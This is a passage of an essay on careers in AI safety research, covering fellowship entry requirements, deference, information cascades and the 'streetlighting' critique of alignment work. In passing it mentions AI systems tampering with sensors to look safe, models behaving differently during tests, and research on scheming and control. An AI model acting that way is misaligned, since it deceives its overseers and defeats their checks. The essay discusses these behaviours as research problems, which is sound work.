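The share of the accessible course's 2022 participants who worked on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%, according to *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024). Some of them would have moved into the field anyway, and the figure doesn't show how well they understood the arguments. But if Ngo had put off most of the participants, some of those who joined the field might not have done so.

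The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship comes closest to requiring applicants to understand the arguments first. For its 2026 round, it expected them to know core ideas such as instrumental convergence, reward hacking and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can be very intelligent and still have almost any goal. Even governance applicants needed to know the basics of machine learning, such as the difference between training and test data.

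During the programme, the fellowship also set aside about four and a half hours a week for reading, discussion and talks, alongside 5 to 10 hours of project work. It told applicants that advancing their careers was only a secondary aim and that it couldn't pay them. That probably puts off people who mainly want a prestigious job, but also people who can't afford to work for free.

MATS tests applicants' reasoning and research skills rather than their understanding of the arguments. *Self study*, a directory of courses, lists a strategy curriculum that MATS runs as part of its programme, so participants learn some strategy after they join.

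Requiring applicants to know the arguments could turn away able people. The field badly needs experienced managers and specialists from other fields, who are less likely than students to have read much about AI risk. Sydney's organisers seem aware of this. One of the best fellows in their original programme had never done an AI safety programme before. They are also less strict about the core concepts if someone knows a particular threat well, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and may accept people who promise to learn the basics of machine learning before the programme starts.

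That last exception would work well for the arguments too. A programme could admit someone in October for their other skills and ask them to do the reading before January. It would lose few good applicants, and everyone could follow the discussions. The programme should ask fellows to explain a threat model in their own words, though, because someone can learn to define instrumental convergence without being able to say whether it leads to a catastrophe.

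### What it costs to wait

The basic arguments don't take long to learn. Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* has 75 minutes of talks and exercises. At the MIT student group MAIA, the summer 2026 version of *AI Safety Fundamentals* had eight weekly meetings and no work between them. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* puts BlueDot's course at about 30 hours over eight weeks, including a project. By comparison, yeedrag spent about 22 hours on a single unsuccessful application to MATS.

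A short course may teach the student only to sketch the argument, and perhaps only one side of it. The introductory course described in *Reflections on Lens Academy* relies on a book that argues that an AI takeover is a risk, although the organisers plan to add other material. She might need another week or two of full-time work to reconstruct the argument and answer objections.

Suppose she has two years in which her research can make a difference, perhaps because AI will do most of it after that. If she spends two weeks on the arguments, she has 102 weeks left instead of 104. The reading is worthwhile if it makes those weeks at least 2% more useful on average, for example by steering her away from a poor project. If the reading makes her miss an application deadline and wait six months for the next one, it has to help much more:

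| Time in which her research can matter | Improvement needed after a two-week delay | Improvement needed after a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2% | 33% |
| One year | 4% | 100% |

These figures are too pessimistic because they leave out anything useful she could do while she waits, such as reading in the evenings or doing a small project of her own. Still, the less time she expects to have, the worse it is to miss a round of fellowships. A two-week delay to understand the arguments better would be easy to justify, but a six-month delay would be hard to justify.

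Some people will study the arguments and decide not to join. *On the Brutality of Amdahl's Law* (2026) describes a three-week visit to Berkeley, after which the writer chose not to stay and work on AI safety, partly because they no longer believed superintelligence would transform the world explosively. If such people are wrong, the field loses researchers it could have used. But a fellow who reaches the same conclusion in week ten has already taken up a place and a mentor's time, and mentors are scarce.

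### Before joining or before choosing an agenda

A weaker version of "understand first" is easier to defend: newcomers can join a fellowship before they understand the relevant arguments, but they should understand them before they commit to a research agenda. The student could use a first project to learn how research works, argue with people who know more than she does, and then decide what to work on for the next few years.

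This works only if she can change direction afterwards. A reader of Banerjee's post had advised fellows on another programme to switch topics whenever they found a flaw in the reasons for their work. The reader argued that catching up with the latest research on a new topic is relatively easy in AI safety, so people should usually care more about a problem's importance than about how well it fits their skills. But learning a new topic may be easier than persuading a programme to fund the change, since MATS's scoring favours applicants who have already worked on something similar.

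The advice that follows from the two claims also depends on the programme. Sydney welcomes people who are still deciding what to do, so the student could join with a grasp of the basics and choose an agenda there. At MATS, she has to rank mentors before she is accepted. Unless she finds a mentor who gives fellows a lot of freedom, she would be choosing an agenda when she applied, so even under the weaker claim she should do the reading first.

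It would be enough by then for her to write out how each of her preferred mentors' projects might prevent a catastrophe and mark the steps she can't check, even if she can't defend the whole argument for AI risk. With only a few weeks before the deadline, she will have to rely on other people for many of those steps.

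## Relying on other people's judgement about what to work on

When the physics student ranks mentors partly on other people's word, she is deferring. Deference means adopting a belief or a choice because someone trusted holds it, without checking the reasons. The alternative is an inside view, a belief that someone holds because they have followed the reasons for it. (Forecasters use "inside view" differently, for a guess from intuition that ignores how often similar things have happened.)

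### Facts, priorities and projects

Deferring to others is usually safest on questions of fact. If the student believes that hidden traits don't spread between models built on different base models, she is trusting the people who ran the experiment. Other researchers can repeat it, so they would probably find any mistake.

She might also defer to others on priorities, such as whether the field should put more effort into studying hidden traits than into monitoring. The answer depends on guesses about future AI systems, and someone who guesses wrong may not find out for years.

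Her own choice of project also depends on what she is good at, who could supervise her, and how many people already work on the topic. A senior researcher could be right that monitoring matters most and still be wrong that she should work on it.

Someone who is reliable about facts may not be reliable about priorities. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, suggests asking how much feedback a person gets from the world, and whether they would know if they were wrong. He feels more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians can find out whether a proof works. He would trust a Cambridge professor about mathematics, but not about the best way to teach it. By the same test, the student should trust her mentor much more about how to train a model than about which agenda will matter in 2028.

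### The case for deferring

Many researchers have thought for years about questions the student has considered for only weeks. Even those researchers can't check everything, so a specialist in interpretability has to trust other people about biological weapons. After more than a year of full-time safety research, Nanda was still very confused about much of the field. He points out that people need several years of a PhD to develop an inside view of one narrow subject, and he thinks the question of whether AI could end humanity is harder than most thesis topics. After two weeks of reading, the student could reconstruct the arguments, but she couldn't judge them better than the experts.

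Telling newcomers to think for themselves can also do harm. When Nanda was entering the field, people told him to form an inside view. He took this to mean that he had to work out, alone and before he graduated, whether AI safety was a real problem and which agenda was best. He also thought it was shameful to work on something because smart people recommended it. Since smart people disagreed, the task seemed impossible, and he almost gave up on the field.

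Nanda got past this by trying the work. He took a year out, did three internships in different kinds of research, and asked the people he met how their work was supposed to help. A researcher at OpenAI told him he had also started without clear views and had formed them gradually on the job. Nanda then joined Anthropic's interpretability team without being sure it was his best option, partly because he could leave within months if it wasn't.

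Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen describes having a harder time in *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022). She was a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree in machine learning, and she helped run a local effective altruism group. For several years she found reasons not to decide what she thought about AI risk. First she told herself she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to work on it anyway, and then that other risks mattered more.

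Meanwhile, her friends were deferring to her. One said he now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think the risk was important. In fact, she hadn't made up her mind, and he had taken her hesitation as expert evidence.

Hyvärinen then read two books on the subject and took an introductory course. She noticed that in discussions she had started to play an "AI safety compatible" version of herself, who used the right terms and had read the right posts. After each meeting she felt relieved that nobody had noticed she was pretending. This made it hard to change her real opinions, because she updated only the ones she was pretending to have. She was also afraid of concluding that AI risk was unimportant, because that would mean the movement she liked had made a huge mistake, and she might have to leave it.

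These are only two people's experiences, and people who found the question easy have less reason to write about it. But these two accounts show that pressure to have an opinion can lead people to hide their uncertainty instead of resolving it. The designer of the course read Hyvärinen's essay and guessed that she remained unconvinced largely because her standards were unusually high. If so, the group was missing doubts that were worth hearing.

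### Nanda's four reasons for an inside view

Nanda still thinks people should try to form their own views, and gives four possible reasons. The first is that thinking for yourself leads to more accurate beliefs. He doubts this, because it doesn't seem hard to find smarter people who have thought about a problem for longer, and to average their opinions.

Another reason is that a community benefits when its members think independently. Even if a newcomer is usually wrong, she may notice a flaw in an argument that everyone else has missed. Nanda accepts this but wouldn't spend more than 5% of his effort on it.

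He cares most about motivation because he finds it very hard to work on something he doesn't believe in, though he says this varies from person to person.

The last reason is research quality. Researchers make many small decisions every day, and they make better ones if they understand why the work matters and what is really going on. Nanda gives the example of ten good researchers who each believe in a different agenda. He would give each a 10% chance of being right, but he would get much more done by fully adopting the view of one picked at random than by acting on the average of all ten.

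This example supports deference about as much as it supports independence. Someone who adopts a randomly chosen researcher's whole view can use it to guide daily decisions, but has chosen the agenda without any judgement of their own. The example is a good argument that students should learn a mentor's reasons thoroughly, but not that they must first work out which mentor is right.

Nanda's doubt about accuracy is reasonable for one person who can consult many experts. But averaging ten experts helps much less if nine of them got their opinion from the tenth. Nanda worries about this himself. Suppose he works on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob is a little sceptical of Alice, but sees that two people believe in it and joins them. Charlie then sees three believers, even though only one of them may have checked the reasons.

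### How sensible people can copy a mistake

Economists call it an information cascade when people follow others' choices instead of their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly.

Suppose fellows choose one after another between two agendas, A and B. One is better, but at the start nobody has any reason to favour either. Each fellow forms a private judgement that is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Fellows can see what earlier fellows chose but not why, and they toss a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced.

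1. The first fellow follows her own judgement and chooses A.
2. The second can tell from this that the first judged A to be better. If he agrees, he chooses A. If he disagrees, the two judgements cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose he also chooses A. The third fellow now chooses A even if her own judgement favours B, because two choices of A outweigh one judgement against it.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have chosen A whatever she thought, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and he also chooses A. So does everyone after him.

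If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third fellow starts again as if she were the first.

To see how often this goes wrong, suppose A really is better. The first two fellows both judge correctly 36% of the time. The first is right and the second wrong 24% of the time, and in half of those cases the second still chooses A because of the coin toss. So both choose A 48% of the time. By the same reasoning, both choose B 28% of the time. In the other 24% of cases they choose differently, and the process starts again with the next two.

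The third fellow is right to ignore her own judgement. The first two fellows would both choose A 48% of the time if A is better, and 28% of the time if B is better. Her own judgement would favour B 60% of the time if B is better, and 40% of the time if A is better. Together, these give A a 53% chance of being the better agenda, even though her own judgement favours B.

A cascade almost always starts quickly. After ten fellows, the chance that none has started is less than 0.1%. About 37% of cascades (28 out of every 76) settle on the wrong agenda.

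| Who decides | Chance of choosing the wrong agenda |
|---|---|
| One fellow alone | 40% |
| A long line of fellows who see each other's choices | 37% |
| A majority vote of three independent fellows | 35% |
| A majority vote of 101 independent fellows | 2% |

So a hundred fellows in a line do slightly worse than three who vote without seeing each other's choices. Each fellow in the line still does a little better by copying than by relying on her own judgement, but the people behind her do worse because they never learn what she thought.

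A group can even do worse when its best-informed member goes first. Suppose the first fellow is right 61% of the time, everyone else 60%, and they all know this. The second fellow should always copy the first, so the whole line is right 61% of the time. If the first fellow is right only 59% of the time, the second follows his own judgement, which gives later fellows more information, and the line ends up right about 66% of the time. A fellowship that starts a discussion of agendas with its most respected mentor's opinion may therefore learn less than one that asks the mentor to speak last.

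Cascades are also easy to break, because the choices of a thousand people may rest on what the first two thought. If private judgements are right 75% of the time, 81% of cascades settle on the right option. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that this rises to 86% with an average of one new piece of public evidence per thousand people, and to 98% with ten.

In laboratory versions, people draw coloured marbles from a bag and announce in turn which colour they think is more common. In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), the philosopher Kevin Zollman reviews these experiments and reports that groups waste information much as the theory predicts, but individuals behave less predictably. Some rely on their own marbles when they should copy others, which helps the people after them. But many don't realise that the later announcements in a cascade add no information, which makes the problem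 worse.

### How well the model fits a small field with few funders

Some of the assumptions fit AI safety well. Newcomers arrive in rounds and can see which agendas have attracted mentors and earlier fellows, but they can't tell how many of those people reached their view independently. If Banerjee is right that a large share of fellows can't explain a threat model, many of those choices contain little information. Researchers also rarely find out whether their work reduced the danger, so public evidence that could break a cascade is rare.

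Other assumptions of the model fit badly. Researchers publish their reasons, so the student can read an argument for monitoring as well as count the people who do it. In a version of the model where everyone can see earlier people's private evidence, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes the group's choice. There are also more than two agendas, and the best one for a mathematician may not suit an engineer. Finally, a cascade can last forever only if nobody gets evidence strong enough to outweigh everyone else's choices. A striking experiment could provide such evidence about today's models, but it is much harder to get about systems that don't exist yet.

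The model also assumes that nobody gains by agreeing with others. In AI safety people often do, because a popular agenda has more mentors, grants and jobs. With perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers and one dominant funder, a few early judgements can decide which agendas people get paid to pursue. A fellow who doubts the popular agenda may still work on it for the salary. This makes a mistake harder to correct than in the model, since new evidence might change her opinion without changing what she can afford to work on. But a single large funder could also break a cascade by paying a few good researchers to pursue a neglected agenda.

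The comparison with 101 independent judges overstates how accurate independent judgement would be, at least in this field. Fellows who took the same introductory course and read the same posts will make some of the same mistakes, so a vote among them would be wrong more than 2% of the time. The figures therefore don't estimate how often AI safety researchers pick the wrong agenda, but they are a good reason not to assume that hundreds of people have checked a popular one.

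### Whether researchers should communicate less

Researchers might try to prevent cascades by sharing all their evidence as well as their choices, but sharing evidence can also make a group settle too early, as Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, first published in 2007.

His example has four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. At first they give it a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better. Each tests whichever treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. Both get mildly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening. After all four share their results, even the most optimistic gives the new treatment only a 46% chance. All four then use the old treatment, which reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen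 only her own result, she would still have given the new treatment about a 56% chance and tested it again.

Something similar could happen to a research agenda. If two discouraging papers persuade everyone to leave it, nobody will produce the evidence that would bring them back.

Zollman then simulated small groups with different patterns of communication. Groups in which each person heard from only two neighbours, as if they sat in a ring, found the better option more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone. But they took much longer, because evidence for the better option also spread slowly.

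*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later found that the ring's advantage holds only in special conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better option and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

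Communicating less therefore helps only when learning is hard, that is, when the group is small, each round brings little data, and the options are difficult to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than ignoring good data. Some people could keep testing an option that looks worse, or the group could require more evidence before giving it up.

AI safety arguably meets all three conditions, since most agendas have few researchers, evidence is limited, and people can't easily tell which agenda reduces risk more. But the field may have only a few years, which is too little time to learn a hundred times more slowly. The simulations also assume that enough testing will reveal the better option, which is doubtful for research on future AI systems.

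It also matters whom people talk to. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 perfectly rational, honest people who each started with one piece of evidence. When people mixed freely, the group did best if they could exchange a lot of evidence. But when they talked mainly to people who already agreed with them, exchanging a lot made the group less accurate than exchanging a little, and it split into opposing camps. People who started out wrong kept receiving evidence for the same wrong answer. The student may therefore benefit more from one conversation with someone who thinks filtering is hopeless than from a fifth with her prospective mentor's team.

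People may also follow their colleagues even when they know better. In the models from *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a wish to fit in usually made people less likely to choose well. Much of a community could hold accurate beliefs but act against them, so their actions produced no evidence that could have persuaded the others.

This work gives much better support to keeping several approaches going for a while when a problem is hard than to the idea that safety researchers should keep their results to themselves, which it does little to support. Researchers can share everything they know and still divide themselves between agendas. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue that many different things that help groups solve problems, from stubborn individuals to sparse communication,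 do so by keeping multiple approaches alive for a time. Zollman reaches a similar conclusion in his 2025 review, and adds that this makes consensus slower.

### Two unhealthy cultures

Shlegeris worries that a community can get deference wrong in two opposite ways. In the first, people are embarrassed to ask questions or to admit that an argument doesn't persuade them, and nobody practises finding flaws in shared beliefs. Newcomers notice that members can't defend their beliefs, and those who care most about checking claims leave.

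In the second, people look down on anyone who believes something because they trust someone else. Members can't learn from colleagues who know more, and work that doesn't require a view on the whole problem, such as operations, has low status. Shlegeris wants people to be able to do such work without feeling insecure about understanding the arguments less well than full-time researchers.

Hyvärinen's discomfort in discussions fits the first culture, and Nanda's anxiety came from something like the second. A newcomer can suffer from both if she feels she must have her own opinion and that it must match the accepted one.

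The cascade model helps explain what is wrong with both cultures. In the first, fellows hide their private judgements, so nobody can combine them. In the second, fellows ignore what others know, and each of them is wrong 40% of the time. A group does much better if its members share their own judgements and then act on the combined judgement of the group.

Shlegeris remarked in his essay on the subject that people tend to have better opinions the longer they have been in effective altruism. A reader objected that the opposite is true wherever the movement is systematically wrong, because people who stay longer absorb more of its mistakes. If AI risk were overrated, for example, experienced members would be the worst people to ask. Shlegeris replied that he had meant his claim to hold on average, and agreed that members' opinions are correlated.

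The reader also thought it odd to discuss only deference to other members, since a newcomer could defer to experts outside the movement. But outsiders' opinions don't settle the matter either. When Nanda wrote, he thought most of the world considered AI safety nonsense. He took this as a reason to think hard before committing a career to it, but he didn't adopt the majority's view. Someone who wants to defer still has to decide whom to trust, which requires at least some understanding of the arguments.

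### When to defer and how to record it

The student can reasonably defer to others about facts that other researchers could check, and about a first project that she can leave after three months. She could also reasonably defer if she were an engineer or an operations manager who had found someone trustworthy to set the direction. Nanda thinks people can do excellent work in such roles without a clear inside view, and that the main downside is lower motivation.

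She should defer less when she is about to commit several years to an agenda, because a mistake would have worse consequences and she would have time to look into the reasons. People whose choices others copy should also defer less. They include mentors, grantmakers and career advisers, and Hyvärinen became one of them without knowing it.

When the student talks to experts, she should try to learn their reasons as well as their conclusions. Nanda asks researchers how, concretely, their work reduces the risk from AI and where they disagree most with their colleagues. He then repeats their answers in his own words and asks what he got wrong. Explaining something he hasn't understood is awkward, so this quickly shows him where he is confused or only deferring to the researcher.

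To avoid starting cascades, Nanda keeps apart what he believes "by my own lights" and what he believes after taking other people's views into account. The student could do this in a short table, here with invented numbers:

| Claim | Her own view | After counting other people's views | Whom she relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tests can miss a harmful tendency | 60% | 85% | METR's reviewers, who saw evidence that Anthropic didn't publish |
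| Some filter could stop hidden traits from spreading | 25% | 35% | Her preferred mentor, who has tried several filters but also wants fellows for the project |
| Hidden traits deserve more researchers than they have | 40% | 50% | Two senior researchers, one of whom persuaded the other |

She should use the third column when deciding what to do. But if another fellow asks whether hidden traits deserve more researchers, she should answer 40% and mention the two senior researchers' opinion separately. If she answered 50%, he might count their opinion twice, once from them and once from her.

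She can also use the last column to decide when to reconsider. If she finds out that her mentor has given up on filters, she can lower the 35% even before she understands why. Because one of the two senior researchers persuaded the other, she should count their views as little more than one opinion, however confident they both sound.

In the first week of a fellowship, before any mentor has spoken, each fellow could privately write down which agenda seems most promising and give one reason. The organisers could then publish all the answers together.

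## Streetlighting: working on what is easy to measure

Streetlighting means working on a problem because progress on it is easy to make or measure, not because it matters most. A fellow who says an agenda looks promising because she could finish a paper on it by March may be streetlighting. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

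### When an easy problem is the right choice

Researchers often have good reasons to choose an easy problem. Suppose solving a hard problem would do 100 units of good, but a researcher has only a 1% chance of solving it. Solving an easier one would do 10 units of good, and she has a 50% chance. She can expect to do 1 unit of good by working on the hard problem and 5 by working on the easier one, so she should choose the easier one. In making this choice, she considers both the problem's tractability, meaning how easy it is to make progress on, and the value of solving it. A researcher who was streetlighting would consider only the 50% chance, and would choose the same problem even if solving it did no good.

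Researchers also simplify hard problems on purpose. The physics student could test her filters on a small model because it takes little compute to train. She would be assuming that small models pass on hidden traits the same way large ones do, and she could check that later. She would be streetlighting if she found out that the assumption was false but kept improving her filters for small models because the results looked good.

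Two people can therefore run the same experiment when only one of them is streetlighting, and their papers might look identical. A better way to tell them apart would be to ask each of them what they would do if they learned that the easy problem had nothing to do with the danger.

### Why researchers might drift towards easy problems

In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most people in AI safety were streetlighting. He offered three explanations, and the most important was selection.

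Wentworth imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, even though it is hard to measure whether they make a catastrophe less likely.

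To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one. Each year, 30% of the people on the hard problem stay with it, compared with 80% on the easy one (both rates are invented).

| | People on the hard problem | People on the easy problem | Share on the easy problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After one year | 30 | 80 | 73% |
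| After two years | 9 | 64 | 88% |
| After three years | 3 | 51 | 95% |

This calculation doesn't include the value of the two problems. The easy problem would end up with 95% of the remaining researchers whether solving it prevented a catastrophe or achieved nothing. So if most of a field works on easy problems, its researchers haven't necessarily chosen badly, and Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones.

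The 95% also applies only to a single group of newcomers. If 100 people started on each problem every year, the easy one would eventually have about 78% of all researchers. But newcomers need mentors, and after three years the first group would include 51 possible mentors for the easy problem and 3 for the hard one. Later newcomers would probably favor the easy problem, especially if they copied earlier choices or needed a visible result by the end of a fellowship.

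Funders could make a large difference by giving longer grants. If these raised the share of people who stay on the hard problem from 30% to 60% a year, 22 of them would be left after three years, 19 more than otherwise, and the easy problem's share would fall to 70%. The money would be well spent only if some of those extra 19 were making progress. Alice wasn't, and a longer grant might just have kept her stuck.

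Selection can't explain why newcomers avoid hard problems from the start, so Wentworth adds a second explanation, which he calls flinching. His example is Carol, who is also working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, to make everything look fine when it isn't. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, but she sees nowhere to begin and within seconds goes back to something easier.

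Carol might then justify what she has done by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that partial progress is still useful, or that her work will help make near-term AI safe enough to solve the rest. But Wentworth thinks she usually doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

In his third explanation, the chief executive of an AI company wants to win the race to build advanced AI and consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is so difficult that nobody should be racing. The other has a theory that, interpreted generously, might allow it. The executive makes the second theory official company policy, and staff later come to believe a version even more favorable to racing.

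Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual list of research agendas and the assumptions behind each, offers some support for this. The most heavily staffed approach at AI companies is to keep adjusting models until their output looks right. According to Arb, this relies on many hopeful assumptions, such as that models can't easily deceive people without practice, and that training them to do what people want will also stop them from doing what people don't want. All of these assumptions are convenient for a company that wants to keep building AI.

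However, people inside the companies express inconvenient views. evhub first shared his worries about future alignment with Anthropic staff, and Lindsey published doubts about alignment training on an Anthropic site. Companies evidently don't select only optimists. It is harder to tell whether the pessimists influence how fast the companies develop AI.

### The replies to Wentworth

Wentworth mostly takes it as given that the field is streetlighting, and apologises to the researchers he is criticising. He says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, and links to other posts for the detailed arguments. Alice, Bob and Carol are invented, so their story shows how streetlighting could spread but isn't evidence that it has.

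The most detailed reply accused him of a nirvana fallacy, or rejecting something useful because it falls short of an ideal. The commenter pointed out that older language researchers had made the same complaint about neural networks, thinking that they only copied surface patterns and that progress on them wasn't progress towards real intelligence. Those researchers were wrong, although the networks really were shallow in some ways. The commenter also thought that at least 90% of papers at a major machine-learning conference contribute nothing to more general AI, yet the field advances alarmingly fast. Some AI safety work could therefore be very good even if a lot of it is poor.

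Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is poor, but he worried that in alignment the most popular work was poor too, so newcomers would copy the wrong things. The commenter replied that this had also been true of AI in general, since many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how models improve with size.

Their views ended up closer than they had started. Wentworth said that interpretability suffered less from bad selection than other areas, and could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. But he still considered scalable oversight, as practised, basically useless for aligning AI that is much smarter than people. He thought the same about deliberately training models to misbehave in order to study them, except that frightening demonstrations might help politically.

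Another commenter doubted that flinching happens, because people in AI safety gain respect by pointing out new difficulties. The commenter thought around 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem. They also asked why Wentworth couldn't convince the people working on these agendas if the agendas were so clearly hopeless.

Others defended him. One had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety and thought that the vast majority were doing comfortable work with clear results. Another said that researchers usually accept the criticism that their work won't solve alignment, but say it could be part of a larger solution. The second defender replied that it is difficult to fit work into a larger solution if nobody knows what that solution looks like.

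These are impressions of different groups of people, so they could all be accurate. The person who doubted flinching mostly knew researchers at established organisations, and said that things might be very different in academia or around MATS.

The flinching account is also hard to test. Wentworth says that anyone who loses an argument about their work will promptly find another excuse, but a researcher with a sound agenda would also refuse to give it up and have an answer to most objections. Carol's excuses are better treated as claims to check. If she says that near-term AI will solve the harder problem, others can ask her which part it will solve, how anyone will know the answer is right, and why her work is needed first.

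Other critics directed the charge at theoretical alignment work instead. They said this work has no reliable feedback, so a researcher can produce elegant mathematics for years without learning whether it applies to real AI. One was tempted to call all such work streetlighting because it looks rigorous but relies on toy models that leave out the difficult details, though the same commenter admitted that this was somewhat unfair.

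A defender of theory replied that experiments also need concepts. Suppose researchers find a pattern that appears inside a model whenever the model deceives someone. The pattern might mean that the model intends to deceive, or only that it is thinking about someone else's deception. To tell these apart, researchers need a clearer idea of what they are looking for, and more measurements of the same kind won't provide it.

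Both theorists and experimenters can streetlight. An experimenter may choose a problem because it comes with a score, and a theorist may choose one because it leads to tidy proofs. One person who shared Wentworth's worries expected the field as it was in 2024 to solve the real problems eventually through "collective iterative streetlighting", but thought it would take far too long.

### Would physicists do better?

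Wentworth blames the problem largely on recruitment. He says that for several years the main source of new alignment researchers was university effective altruism groups, whose members are mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks these recruits lack the skill to find a way into the hardest problems. In his experience, physicists tend to see a way in as soon as they understand the difficulty. He therefore wants the field to recruit people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc and give them a community mostly separate from the existing one. He cares more about the skill than the degree, and has only an undergraduate degree himself.

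He gives no figures for any of this. His main example is ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, where many attendees were working on hard problems and making progress. His own selection argument weakens this example, because people who had tried the same problems and given up would have had little reason to attend. The conference therefore can't show what share of physicists find a way to make progress on these problems.

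Researchers may also see how to start on a problem without making progress on it. Physicists can usually test a theory with an experiment or an observation, which stops them from following a wrong idea for too long. One commenter noted that when they can't, as in string theory, they argue for decades about whether the work is worthwhile. Physicists who move into alignment bring their mathematics but lose most of these tests. They may also be drawn to the parts of alignment that resemble physics, which would be another form of streetlighting.

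Wentworth's claim could still be right, and funders could test it. They could give physicists and machine-learning researchers of similar experience the same hard problem for six months, then have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. The judges would have to include people who disagree with Wentworth about which problems are hard.

His advice is discouraging for the physics student. After trying to train people, he now thinks nothing replaces years of technical study. If AI does most alignment research within two or three years, she would reach the level he recommends too late to use it. She might do better to spend a few weeks on a hard problem and see whether she gets further than Alice did.

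### How researchers are spread over agendas

There is no survey that asks researchers why they chose their problems, but several people have counted what they work on. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* sorts safety papers from three major machine-learning conferences, starting in 2020. These are some of its categories, with each one's share of all the papers it lists:

| Subject | Papers | Share |
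|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Training models to behave well | 457 | 20% |
| Resisting hostile inputs | 298 | 13% |
| Attacking models to find weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control (using AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm) | 9 | 0.4% |

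This is roughly what Wentworth's account predicts. In the larger categories, a researcher can usually test a method on an existing model and measure the result. Scheming is harder to study this way because today's models provide few examples of it, and agent foundations is harder still.

But conferences prefer papers with clear results, so the count would look like this even if many people were working on other things. The nine papers on control, for example, are a poor guide to how much control work there is. Several AI companies have control teams, and Redwood Research, which specialises in control, had about ten staff in 2025.

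Counts of people avoid that problem but have others. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists about 600 people in technical safety, of whom eight work in the three active agent foundations groups. It puts each organisation into a single category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work, "in some sense", on adjusting models until their output looks right, which would be most of the technical field in the other count. Arb must be including many company staff whom the other list leaves out. It also spent only about two hours on each agenda and admits that its list mostly captures work that is easy to write a paper about. Anyone who uses these lists to study streetlighting is therefore also relying on what is easy to measure.

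Despite these flaws, the counts consistently show that very few people work on the theory Wentworth considers central, but they don't show why. MIRI worked on agent foundations for years, but according to the 2025 list, its ten-person research group closed in 2024 and MIRI is now an advocacy organisation. This looks a lot like Alice's move to governance, and MIRI clearly hadn't avoided the hard problem. A low count can mean that people avoided the problem because it was hard, tried it and failed, or had good reasons to expect more from other work.

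### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

Interpretability is the largest category in the conference count, and its researchers have argued openly about which problems to choose. Until 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It then turned to practical safety problems, and Nanda (2025) explained the change on the team's behalf in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

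The team's members had come to believe that their work toward an ambitious goal was streetlighting, although dropping that goal for easier ones looks at first sight like exactly what Wentworth complains about.

Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each component would correspond to a concept people could understand. The team judged its autoencoders by how accurately they could reproduce the original activity from a few components, and the scores improved. But nobody knew what the improvement meant, because a perfect score was out of reach and there was no way to tell how good an imperfect one had to be. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team learned little in the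 first six months about whether the approach would work.

The team learned more when it tried to put the autoencoders to use. It had predicted that a classifier built on their components would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, but the classifier mostly didn't. The components were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model recognises the person in a question. For most other purposes, simpler methods worked as well or better. The team therefore cut back its research on autoencoders, and thinks it would have struggled to make that decision from the old scores.

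Its new method starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Since nobody can study future models yet, the researchers choose a task on a current model that should show whether they are getting closer. If success on the task wouldn't convince them that they had made progress towards the goal, they look for another task.

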